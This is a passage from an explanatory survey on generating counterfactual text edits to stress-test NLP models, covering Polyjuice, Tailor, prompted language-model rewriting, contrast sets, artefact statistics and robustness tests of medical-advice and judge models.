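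Other researchers had mixed results with Polyjuice. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some outputs still contained words such as "BLANK" or "EMPTY", which had to be removed before people could rate them. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, measured how often edits changed a BERT classifier's prediction. Polyjuice with the negation code changed it for 35% of film-review sentences, compared with 88% for GPT-4-Turbo with a simple prompt. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the figures were 39% and 42%. Polyjuice often returned only the question in that task, so McAleese and Keane had to add the answer back.

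A low flip rate is a problem for someone who needs an edit that changes the prediction. It is harder to interpret in a stress test, because the edit may be weak or the classifier may fail to respond to a meaningful one. The negation code often failed in Wu and colleagues' test, so weak edits probably explain much of the 35%.

### Contrast sets without writing

Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice to build contrast sets for sentiment analysis, NLI and duplicate question detection. To avoid labelling many near-identical edits, such as "black" to "white", they used a program that repeatedly picked the edit least similar to those already chosen. Two crowd workers then labelled each edit and marked whether it was fluent. An edit stayed only if both workers agreed on the label and at least one considered the sentence valid. When one of the researchers labelled 100 of the sentiment edits, the labels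 matched the workers' on 88%.

Edits in a contrast set must change the label, so Wu and colleagues discarded the 40% to 63% of edits that kept the original label. They then tested publicly available RoBERTa-based models.

| Task | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Fall in points | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% | 8.9 | 76.1% |
| NLI | 91.6% | 72.3% | 19.3 | 56.4% |
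| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 75.3% | 12.2 | 61.1% |

The consistency figures are too low to be the share of pairs in which the model got both the original and its edit right. If each NLI original had one edit, the two accuracies would imply that this share was at least 63.9%. Most likely, an original with several edits counts as consistent only if the model gets all of them right, as in Gardner and colleagues' handmade sets.

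On those handmade sets, classification models' accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 points, and consistency was about 64%. Wu and colleagues take the similar results as evidence that Polyjuice can replace expert writers. The evidence is encouraging but indirect, because awkward sentences could also lower accuracy. Gardner and colleagues checked for this by measuring human accuracy on some of their sets. Wu and colleagues relied on the workers' agreement and on removing sentences that weren't fluent.

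The sets also don't cover all label changes equally. It is easy to turn two duplicate questions into different ones and hard to do the reverse, so Wu and colleagues started from more duplicates. For the same reason, they started from more entailments in NLI.

The main advantage is speed. Workers took a median of 10 seconds to label an edit. Allowing for the data that failed the quality checks, each usable NLI edit took about 36 seconds. Wu and colleagues compare this with about two minutes to write one by hand before any quality checks, which matches their claim of around 70% less effort. (Elsewhere they give four to five minutes for handwritten edits, which would make the saving larger.)

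The time saved is probably smaller for contrast sets. At 36 seconds per edit, if a tester discards 40% to 63% of the edits, each label-changing edit would take between 60 and 97 seconds. The tester can still use the discarded edits as label-preserving edits.

### Edits that surprise people

Wu and colleagues also used Polyjuice to supplement SHAP, which masks words to estimate how much each one contributed to a prediction. They selected edits that conflicted with the SHAP scores, where changing a word scored as unimportant had a large effect on the prediction or changing one scored as important had little effect.

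In one example, the model labelled the questions "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" as duplicates with 98.2% confidence. Replacing "friend" with "woman" in the second question changed the prediction, even though SHAP gave "friend" a low score. The prediction stayed the same when "suicidal" replaced "in depression", although SHAP gave "depression" a high score.

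Thirteen graduate students with experience in model explanation took part in a test of these edits. In each round, they saw a pair of questions, the model's prediction and the SHAP scores. They could then try up to ten edits of their own and see how the model responded. Finally, they predicted the model's answers on six new edits, including two that Polyjuice had generated and the program had selected as surprising. They were wrong on 45% (±6 points) of the surprising edits, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

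The participants' own experiments may have been too narrow, since 84% of their edits changed words with SHAP scores in the top 15%. They also generalised too readily. One participant replaced "help" with "play with", saw the prediction change, and wrongly expected it to change again when "find" replaced "help".

The 45% error rate applies to edits chosen to be surprising, so it doesn't show how often people misjudge the model in general. Participants made fewer errors on random Polyjuice edits. Surprising edits written by two experts also often misled participants, but the experts needed one and a half to two hours to write them for 20 original sentences. An independent rater judged that 85% of the experts' sentences were likely written by a native speaker, compared with 95% of Polyjuice's.

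Madsen and colleagues question whether such edits explain the model, because the model is used only to filter them, not to write them. Writing edits independently of the model is useful for a stress test, but selecting the surprising ones removes that independence, so the selected edits can't show how common a weakness is.

### Negation and numbers in NLI

An error analysis of an NLI model based on RoBERTa shows how an analyst can move from one odd prediction to a general pattern. The premise was "A woman is holding a baby by a window", and the hypothesis was "This woman is looking out the window". The model correctly answered "neutral". Polyjuice then wrote three negated hypotheses, all of which should also be neutral:

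| Hypothesis | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| This woman is not looking out the window. | Neutral |
| This woman isn't looking out the window. | Contradiction |
| No woman is looking out the window. | Contradiction |

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model's different answers for "is not" and "isn't" reflected a widespread bug. They generated negations for 895 examples that the model had correctly labelled neutral, and grouped the edits by pattern. Both "not" and "n't" changed the prediction to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a determiner such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so in 92.8% of cases.

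Nobody labelled these edits, so the 92.8% measures how often the model's answer changed, not how often it was wrong. Wu and colleagues think some of the new answers were right but many were not. There is a logical reason to suspect errors. If a premise leaves open whether a man is looking out of the window, it also leaves open whether no man is. The training data may explain the model's behaviour, since Román Jaimes found that "no one" and "is no" are also strongly associated with contradiction there.

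The result for "no" led Wu and colleagues to test other changes to the subject. They changed the number in hypotheses that the premise entailed. The model changed its answer in only 64.7% of cases. This fell to 30.2% when the premise didn't state the number, as when it mentioned "a boy and a girl" and the hypothesis changed from "two kids" to "three kids". Wu and colleagues expected every answer to change, which is slightly too strict, because a premise about two women also entails that there is one. Still, the drop to 30.2% suggests that the model was matching numbers instead of counting.

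Some current models handle simple negation much better. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested models on short statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA". Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 99.8% with both "did not" and "didn't". Phi-4 Mini scored 92.3% with "did not" and 85.2% with "didn't". These tests don't cover subjects such as "no one", which are closer to the edits that RoBERTa handled worst.

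Larger models still make mistakes with negation in other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added words such as "not" and "never" to questions that models had answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna about 52%. An example of this mistake would be answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" People rarely ask negated questions like these, so the rates may not reflect ordinary use. RoBERTa often made the opposite mistake, changing its answer when it shouldn't have.

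### Limits

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that eight fixed codes can't cover every useful edit. Polyjuice also picks up biases from its training data, such as producing negative words slightly more often than positive ones in some contexts. Testers who rely on it may therefore miss whole classes of edits, much as human writers do. Wu and colleagues also warn that users may accept its suggestions too readily.

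Polyjuice also cannot identify which changes matter for a task. For NLI, Wu and colleagues sometimes had to choose where to edit the sentence themselves, for example by blanking the preposition in "His surfboard is beneath him" so that Polyjuice could write "next to him".

Newer generators mostly prompt large language models. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares its method with three others of this kind, but not with Polyjuice. Many of these methods prompt the model for an edit that produces a particular label. Polyjuice has no setting for this, so, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out, people must label its outputs before using them in tests that need correct answers.

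## How does Tailor control the meaning of an edit?

*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduces a generator that controls the meaning of an edit using codes for who does what to whom, where and when, whereas Polyjuice's codes describe only the form of the edit.

### Semantic roles

Linguists call these parts of a sentence's meaning semantic roles. *The Proposition Bank* (Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury, 2005) illustrates them with "John broke the window" and "The window broke". The window is the grammatical object of the first sentence and the subject of the second, but its role is the same in both, as the thing that breaks.

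The PropBank corpus labels the roles around every verb in a large collection of news text. One list of roles that suits all verbs is hard to define, so PropBank defines the roles separately for each verb. The roles for "kick" are the kicker, the thing kicked and the instrument, which is a foot by default. The first role is generally the agent, who acts, and the second is generally the patient, the person or thing affected by the action. PropBank also has labels that apply to any verb, for details such as place, time, manner and cause.

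Tailor uses readable names for these roles, such as AGENT, PATIENT and LOCATIVE (place), so that the underlying language model can use what it has already learned about those words. In "In the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient and the operating room is the place.

Swapping roles is a useful stress test because it can reverse a sentence's meaning while keeping almost all of its words. Some of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models failed completely on such swaps. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that roles also influence newer models' internal representations only weakly. In four large language models, the similarity between two sentences' representations reflected their grammar but not whether the same participant was the agent, whereas people's similarity judgements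 did reflect the roles. However, some of the models' attention heads, components that pass information between words, tracked roles reliably.

### The header and the blanks

Tailor's input starts with a header of control codes. After the header comes the text to keep, with numbered blanks where new text can go. For the sentence about the doctor, the header might contain these codes:

| Code | Request |
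|---|---|
| VERB+active+past: comfort | Use "comfort" in the active voice and past tense |
| AGENT+complete: the doctor | Make the agent exactly "the doctor" |
| PATIENT+partial: athlete | Include "athlete" in the patient and add words if needed |
| LOCATIVE+sparse: * | Mention a place, in any words |

Keyword specificity is how much of a phrase the keyword supplies, and its levels are "complete", "partial" and "sparse". If the model has to write the whole sentence, the rest of the input is only "(0), (1) (2) (3).", where each number marks a blank. The original sentence is one correct output, but a sentence that begins "In the hospital" would also satisfy the codes.

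The blanks have no assigned roles, so the model decides which phrase goes where and can leave some blanks empty. This helps when a user adds a phrase without knowing its best position, but it also allows unwanted reordering. To prevent this, the user can leave most of the sentence as ordinary text. If the header contains only the verb and place, the rest of the input becomes "(0), the doctor (1) the athlete." The model can then rewrite the place and the verb, but the wording and positions of "the doctor" and "the athlete" stay the same.

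### Editing the sentence about the doctor

To edit an existing sentence, Tailor first runs a semantic role labeller, a separate model that finds the verb and its roles. The user or a script then changes the codes, and Tailor writes a new sentence. Ross and colleagues provide a set of basic operations for changing the codes.

| Operation | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the tense | past → present | In the operating room, the doctor comforts the athlete. |
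| Change the voice | active → passive | In the operating room, the athlete was comforted by the doctor. |
| Swap the roles | Exchange the agent's and patient's keywords | In the operating room, the athlete comforted the doctor. |
| Move the place | Move its blank to the end | The doctor comforted the athlete in the operating room. |
| Delete the place | Remove its code | The doctor comforted the athlete. |
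| Expand the place | complete → partial | Under the dim light in the operating room, the doctor comforted the athlete. |

The second and third results both put the athlete first, but only the third changes who comforts whom. A tester could therefore use the voice change to preserve the label in most tasks, and the role swap to change the label in tasks that depend on who did what.

Each operation changes only the input, so a user can combine several before the model writes anything. In one example, Ross and colleagues change the tense to the present, relax the patient's keyword from complete to partial, and replace the place with a time phrase that must contain "in". Tailor returns "In the midst of the earthquake, the doctor is comforting the athlete panicking." This follows all three requests, but the model added the earthquake and the athlete's panic. When the codes leave the wording open,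 the model can add content that affects the correct label.

Ross and colleagues tested combined edits on StylePTB, a benchmark with reference answers for requests such as "change to the past tense and the passive voice". They scored outputs with BLEU, which measures how many words an output shares with the reference. Tailor had no extra training for the benchmark, but it beat models trained on combined edits in five of nine combinations. Its worst result was for changing active sentences to the passive voice and present tense, where it scored 31.5 and the trained model scored 50.3. Tailor produced a usable output for only 43 of the 84 sentences in this combination, and each failure counted as zero.

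### Teaching the model to follow the codes

Language models normally learn by maximising the likelihood of the correct text. Ross and colleagues found this objective insufficient for Tailor because a model can often predict the text without using the codes. Suppose the header makes the athlete the agent of "comforted" and the doctor its patient, and the sentence starts with "In the operating room". The model may still write "the doctor comforted the athlete", because doctors comfort people more often in that setting. The setting acts much like a spurious feature, since it predicts the correct text in the training data but can mislead the model when a tester requests something unusual.

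Their solution is unlikelihood training, which also shows the model outputs that it should avoid. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, originally developed it to reduce repetition in generated text. For a set C of unwanted tokens at step t, they add the loss

L = −Σ_{c∈C} log(1 − p(c | x_{<t})),

where p(c | x_{<t}) is the probability that the model gives to token c after the preceding text. With natural logarithms, an unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only about 0.1. Training therefore pushes down hardest on the unwanted tokens that the model is most likely to produce.

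For Tailor, the unwanted output is a sentence that doesn't match its header. Ross and colleagues made these negative examples by keeping a sentence's wording and changing the codes in its header. One header specifies a passive verb in the present tense, with the athlete as the agent and the doctor as the patient, but the text is still "the doctor comforted the athlete". Other negative examples have the wrong keywords or the wrong keyword specificity. Each input had up to three negative versions. The researchers fine-tuned the T5-base model on 223,000 positive and 541,000 negative examples.

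The Tailor paper then compared the full model with a version trained only on the positive examples. Both models received randomly altered codes for 1,000 sentences, and the role labeller checked whether the outputs matched the codes.

| Requested feature | With unlikelihood training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 74.3% | 72.2% |
| Tense | 80.3% | 70.2% |
| Voice | 81.6% | 76.1% |
| Semantic role | 70.5% | 60.3% |
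| Keyword content | 64.5% | 45.1% |
| Keyword specificity | 64.5% | 45.1% |

Unlikelihood training improved every score and kept the edits closer to the originals. Scores improved most for keywords, where a model trained without it can most easily fall back on common phrases. Tailor still missed the requested keyword content about a third of the time.

Some of those failures were unavoidable, because random changes can produce contradictory codes. One of the researchers checked 98 generated phrases by hand and found that 14 had codes that no text could satisfy. Ross and colleagues therefore consider the scores a lower bound for carefully designed edits. The scores are also noisy, as the labeller's verdicts correlated with the researcher's at about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

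### Recreating contrast sets

Ross and colleagues used Tailor to recreate contrast sets for four tasks, to see whether it could replace some manual writing. They wrote an editing strategy for each task and applied it to 100 original examples.

| Task | Original | Edit | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about a paragraph | Does Deadpool have a kid in the comics? (Yes) | Does his bride have a kid in the comics? (No) | 82% |
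| Parsing | It has a diverse range of food at all prices and styles. ("At" phrase belongs to "food") | It has a diverse range of food at every turn. ("At" phrase belongs to "has") | 65% |
| Temporal relations | More than 200 people would be watching the game, the chief said. (Watching comes after saying) | More than 200 people watched the game, the chief said. (Watching comes before saying) | 71% |
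| Question-answering implications | How did the Huguenots defend themselves? (Their own militia) | Who has defended themselves by setting up their own militia? (The Huguenots) | 81% |

For the yes/no questions, the strategy replaces a phrase in the question with one from the paragraph that can play the same role. In the implications task, it builds a new question from an existing question and its answer.

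Two of the researchers judged the results. They counted an original as valid if at least one edit changed the correct answer and was fluent or needed only minor fixes. They checked one edit per original for three of the tasks but up to ten for parsing, so the 65% for parsing would have been lower if they had checked only one. The percentages measure how often Tailor gives a person a useful starting point, and a fully automatic test would need a stricter standard.

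The parsing result also varies with the direction of the edit. Moving a phrase from a noun to the verb worked for 82% of the originals, but the reverse worked for only 48%. PropBank's roles attach to verbs, so Tailor has a code that marks "at every turn" as the place where something happens. It has no code for attaching "with bacon on them" to "sausages", so the user can only add "with" to the keywords, which doesn't guarantee the right structure.

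People still have to check the labels. In the Deadpool example, the part of the paragraph that Ross and colleagues quote mentions his daughter with a former flame, but not whether his bride has children. Someone who read only that part might call the edited question unanswerable.

Models did much worse on the edited examples. Ross and colleagues used T5-base for yes/no questions and temporal relations, and RoBERTa for question answering.

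| Task | Original test data | Earlier contrast set | Tailor's contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 82.8% | 64.8% | 64.7% |
| Question answering | 91.8% | 66.1% | 55.3% |
| Temporal relations | 70.3% | 49.4% | 42.3% |

The nearly identical scores for yes/no questions are encouraging, but the two sets may still expose different errors. On the other two tasks, accuracy was 7 to 11 points lower on Tailor's edits. These edits may expose more weaknesses, concentrate on one type of error, or be harder to understand. Ross and colleagues don't report human accuracy on them, which would help to separate these explanations. They treat the scores as a sanity check on a small number of examples, since a tester can make accuracy as low as they like by targeting a known weakness.

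On the parsing task, Tailor reused words more than human editors did when moving phrases from nouns to verbs. Its ratio of unique words to all new words was 0.78, compared with 0.99 for people. But only about 6% of the unique words overlapped, so Tailor could supply edits that human writers would miss.

### Testing for dataset artefacts

A contrast set can have its own spurious features. If most edited questions with the word "bride" have the answer "no", a model could learn to answer from that word alone. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) developed a statistical test for such features. They assume that in a language-understanding task, no single word should by itself help predict the label. If there are two equally likely labels, each should then appear with any given word 50% of the time.

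For a word that appears n times, with a share p̂ of those appearances having the label "yes", the test calculates

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

The value z measures how far p̂ is from 50%, relative to the variation expected by chance. If 60% of the questions containing a word have the answer "yes", z is 1 for 25 questions, 2 for 100 and 4 for 400. The test can therefore detect a weak association in a common word, which a ranking by percentage alone would miss.

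Weak associations can still influence models. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the strongly associated words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Single words are unnatural inputs, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

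Ross and colleagues applied the test to the yes/no questions and treated any word with z above 2 or below −2 as an artefact. Many words in the original data crossed this threshold, but most words in Tailor's contrast set did not. About 5% of unbiased words would cross it by chance.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the same bias gives a larger z in a larger dataset and Ross and colleagues don't report the sizes of the two sets. The balance of answers could also matter. If "yes" is the more common answer in the original data, even a word such as "the" will appear with "yes" more than half the time. Eisenstein notes that the definition also works if we require each word to be independent of the label, which would allow for an uneven balance.

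Label-changing edits don't automatically remove artefacts either. If every edit reverses the label, a word that predicts "positive" in the original texts and survives the edit will predict "negative" in the edited ones. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edits remove these associations if they change the label about half the time. Their results on handmade edits fit this prediction. Most artefacts disappeared from the yes/no questions, where the median rate of label changes across words was 43%, but film reviews, where the rate was 100%, showed no visible improvement.

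Eisenstein's example of "wasn't" shows that passing the test also doesn't make a feature irrelevant. He argues that an association between a word and the label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Almost any realistic dataset has some such associations.

### Tailor compared with Polyjuice

Unlike Polyjuice, Tailor doesn't need paired sentences, because its training examples come from single sentences whose roles people have already labelled. Users can therefore add new kinds of edit more easily, by changing the codes instead of collecting examples.

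However, Tailor needs a semantic role labeller for new sentences and a strategy for each task. Polyjuice can suggest edits from the original sentence alone, which helps someone who doesn't yet know what to test. Tailor is better suited to specific questions, such as whether a model detects that the agent and patient have been swapped. Ross and colleagues expect Tailor to save more work on large datasets than it takes to write the strategies, but they don't report how long writing them took.

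Large language models have since made generation very fast. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 3,000 contrast examples for SNLI in 90 minutes.

Semantic roles also leave out parts of meaning that a tester may care about. Palmer and colleagues point out that PropBank doesn't represent quantification or coreference (which words refer to the same thing). To change "two dogs" to "three dogs", the user therefore has to supply the new keyword, whereas Polyjuice has a code for quantities. Another of Ross and colleagues' examples adds "because he was in pain" to the sentence about the doctor and the athlete. Tailor's codes mark this phrase as a cause but can't specify whether "he" is the doctor or the athlete.

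### Failed outputs and other languages

Tailor sometimes produces gibberish. For 12 of 300 randomly chosen inputs, it returned long strings of Romanian words such as "sanatate" ("health"). Ross and colleagues suspect that unlikelihood training is responsible, because a model can avoid the unwanted sentences by writing words that almost never appear in English text. They filter out these failures by searching for "sanatate" and using GPT-2 to detect improbable text.

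Smaller errors are harder to catch, such as the stray "'s" in "In case of a bruised hand, the doctor 's comforted the athlete," an output shown in the documentation for Ross and colleagues' software. An edited sentence can also match its codes but describe something absurd. When the researchers swapped roles to create extra training data for NLI, "A lady in shorts is riding a bike" became "A bike is riding a lady in shorts." If a model gets such a sentence wrong, the cause could be the sentence's strangeness rather than a failure to track roles.

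Ross and colleagues designed Tailor to work in any language but evaluated it only in English. Their role labeller scored 86.5 out of 100 on a standard English test, where both missed and wrongly assigned roles lower the score. They warn that labellers can be less reliable for rare roles and for languages with little annotated text. In those cases, Tailor would more often start from a wrong analysis of the sentence.

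## How do large language models write counterfactual text?

Polyjuice and Tailor had to learn their control codes from thousands of examples, but a general-purpose language model needs only an instruction. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the patient's gender in medical messages with the prompt "Please swap the gender in the following text, making no other changes." It asked for "colorful language" to make patients sound more expressive. Neither Polyjuice's codes nor Tailor's semantic roles can specify tone.

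A tester can ask a language model to edit any feature that has a name, but the wording of the instruction is the only specification of the edit. "Colorful language" could mean exclamation marks, slang or a more dramatic account of a patient's symptoms, which might justify different treatment. Nothing enforces the request to make no other changes. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list low controllability among the main problems of prompted models. They also found that quality drops quickly as the input gets longer, with some edits cut short or reduced to a summary.

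### Prompting for an edit

In the simplest design, the tester sends the model a single prompt with the text, its current label and the desired label, and asks for the smallest edit that would change the first label to the second. Many prompts also include a few examples of original texts with their edited versions.

Another design is to choose the words to change and then rewrite them. For "It is a fantastic moment", the first step picks out "fantastic" and the second replaces it with a negative word. The language model can do both steps, or a separate tool can choose the words. A method called CGG scores how much each word contributes to a classifier's prediction and puts the top 25% of words in the prompt.

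*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compared CGG with FIZLE, which makes a single request. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the edits, and BERT was the classifier. CGG did better on news articles labelled by topic, where it changed 53% of predictions and FIZLE changed 42%. It did worse on SNLI hypotheses, where it changed 27% and FIZLE changed 53%. An NLI label depends on how two sentences relate, so a list of important words is less useful there.

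A tester can also ask the model for many rewrites and filter them. Typical filters check that each rewrite is fluent, stays close to the original and makes the intended change. Some researchers discard any edit that a strong classifier doesn't assign to the intended label. This removes failed edits, but it also removes good edits that classifiers get wrong, and a stress test needs those.

### Refinement with feedback

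iFlip, the method that Wang, Wang and Feldhus propose, gives the writer model several chances:

1. The writer receives the text, its predicted label and a target label, and produces an edit.
2. The classifier labels the edit. If it predicts the target label, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the writer receives the failed edit with some feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the writer model's critique of its own edit. The table compares the critique version with a single request, again with Llama 3.3 as the writer and BERT as the classifier.

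| Text edited | Predictions changed by a single request | Predictions changed by iFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| News articles | 41.6% | 90.0% |
| NLI premises | 40.2% | 56.6% |
| NLI hypotheses | 53.4% | 68.0% |

Much of iFlip's gain seems to come from repeated attempts, whatever the feedback. With OLMo2-7B, a smaller model, a single request changed 31% of predictions on news articles, while iFlip changed 74% both with no feedback and with the critique. On NLI premises, feedback that named randomly chosen words gave the highest rate, 67%. Wang, Wang and Feldhus found that the models often rephrased whole sentences without regard to the listed words, and that higher success rates usually came with larger edits.

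iFlip is a search for counterfactual explanations, so its success rate isn't a flip rate for ordinary edits. A stress tester could keep the loop but change the check, for example by asking a separate model whether the requested feature changed and everything else stayed the same.

In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023) present a human-in-the-loop tool. It starts with an SNLI example that is difficult for an NLI model. In one example, the premise is that a man is wearing only red pants, and the hypothesis is that he is wearing a black shirt. The word "only" makes this a contradiction, but the model labeled it "neutral". The tool gives GPT-3 the example and four similar ones, and GPT-3 generates a new sentence pair. The user then corrects the pair and can check how confident the NLI model is in the right label.

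A model trained on a dataset designed for robustness got only about 30% of a small set of these deliberately difficult pairs right.

### Prompted rewriting and word lists

In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues at Google compared prompted rewriting with older methods. They wanted to know whether a toxicity classifier gives comments a higher score for mentioning a particular group. They took 200 non-toxic internet comments that refer to Islam and tried to remove the reference in four ways:

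- **Deletion** removed keywords such as "Muslim".
- **Substitution** replaced the keywords with Christian counterparts.
- **Polyjuice** wrote 16 edits of each comment, half of them with the keywords blanked out.
- **LaMDA**, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, received the instruction "make this not about Muslims" and returned up to 16 rewrites.

For Polyjuice and LaMDA, an automatic filter chose the best edit of each comment, if any passed. Three of the researchers then rated the edits without knowing which method had produced them. They counted an edit as good if it was fluent, didn't refer to Islam, even implicitly, and had a similar meaning to the original comment and deserved the same toxicity label.

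| Method | Edits | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Same label | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

LaMDA did far better than Polyjuice, but substituting words from a list did better still, partly because many words about Islam have a Christian counterpart. On comments about transgender people, substitution succeeded for 35% of 20 comments and LaMDA for 36% of 99. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" doesn't help much, because the new phrase still alludes to transgender issues.

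The filter caused many of LaMDA's failures. In a second experiment with four topics, the top-ranked rewrite failed for 200 of 387 comments. For 105 of these, one of the raters found a plausible rewrite further down the list. Picking those would have raised the success rate from 48% to 75%.

LaMDA could also make several consistent changes that no word list would cover. It turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes. The result makes sense, but it changes gender as well as religion, so a tester couldn't attribute a different toxicity score to religion alone.

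Among the good edits, the toxicity score fell by an average of 0.15 for LaMDA, 0.17 for deletion and 0.08 for substitution. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the classifier may treat any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, in which case replacing Islam with Christianity would hide part of the effect. The instruction "Make this not about Muslims" doesn't specify a replacement, and the measured effect seems to depend on which one is used. Each average also covers a different set of comments, those on which the method succeeded.

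### How close do generated edits come to human ones?

Ratings show whether an edit looks right, but a tester also needs to know whether it gives the same result as a careful human edit. Gat, Calderon and colleagues measured this in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023), using CEBaB, a 2022 dataset of restaurant reviews. For each review, people wrote versions that each changed one of four concepts: food, service, ambiance or noise. In one example from the paper, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter".

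The human edits provide a reference effect for any sentiment model. Let f(x) be the model's probabilities for one to five stars, x the original review, h the human edit and g the generated edit. The reference effect of the change in service is f(h) − f(x), and the estimated effect is f(g) − f(x). One of the error measures is the distance between the two:

‖[f(h) − f(x)] − [f(g) − f(x)]‖ = ‖f(h) − f(g)‖.

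The model's prediction for the original text cancels out, so the error measures the difference between its predictions for the two edits. Suppose the model gives the human edit a 90% chance of four stars and a 10% chance of five, and gives the generated edit 60% and 40%. The error is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42.

Gat and colleagues told ChatGPT which concept to change and which to keep fixed. They compared its edits with those of T5-base, a small model they trained on CEBaB's human edits. They also tried replacing the edits with real reviews, chosen from those that already had the new value, such as good service. The table gives the average error for two of the five sentiment models they tested.

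| Source of the counterfactual | BERT | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Most similar real review, by their best method | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Random real review with the new value | 0.96 | 0.84 |

ChatGPT's edits had less than half the error of a random review, but their error of 0.45 is still large. It is slightly higher than the error in the example above, where 30 percentage points of probability move to a different star rating. Averaging over ten edits from ChatGPT with examples reduced the error for BERT only to 0.42. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because two people would also edit the same review differently. Gat and colleagues don't report the error between two human edits, which would show how much is unavoidable.

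T5-base did best despite being much smaller than ChatGPT. It may have learned the habits of CEBaB's writers, which would raise its score on this measure. Even so, the result suggests that a special-purpose generator is worth considering when a tester already has suitable human edits to train it on.

### Tests of medical advice

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite descriptions of medical cases. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound more emotional ("colorful") or less certain. Five language models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test or referral. Physicians answered the same questions, and the majority vote of three physicians on the original case counted as correct.

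GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the originals, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. When the patient used colourful language, its accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9 points. Changes in tone affected both models more than changes in gender.

Because a more emotional message could be a legitimate reason to recommend more care, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but selecting cases where their majority decision did not change biases this comparison in their favour. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

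These falls might also reflect sensitivity to any rewording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them when the researchers swapped the patient's gender and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the first figure might have reported a gender bias.

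Yang and colleagues then repeated part of the MedPerturb study with two Llama 3.1 models. For each edit, they had a language model write a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. Matching the share matters because paraphrases that change more tokens cause more flips. On the question of managing at home, for example, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%.

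Only 5 of the study's 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing did, all for colourful language and the smaller model. The method can detect strong effects, since swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers to "Is this patient male?" But the study had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect. The results therefore don't rule out a small gender effect.

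Flip rates can hide such effects even in a larger dataset. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But it lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which reduces the odds by roughly 40%. The model was usually so confident that a shift of this size didn't change its answer.

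### Tests of models used as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B to rewrite the worse answer so that it had some appealing feature, such as novelty, but still reached the wrong conclusion. A good judge should still reject it. Across seven open models acting as judges, the average error rate rose by 6.9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

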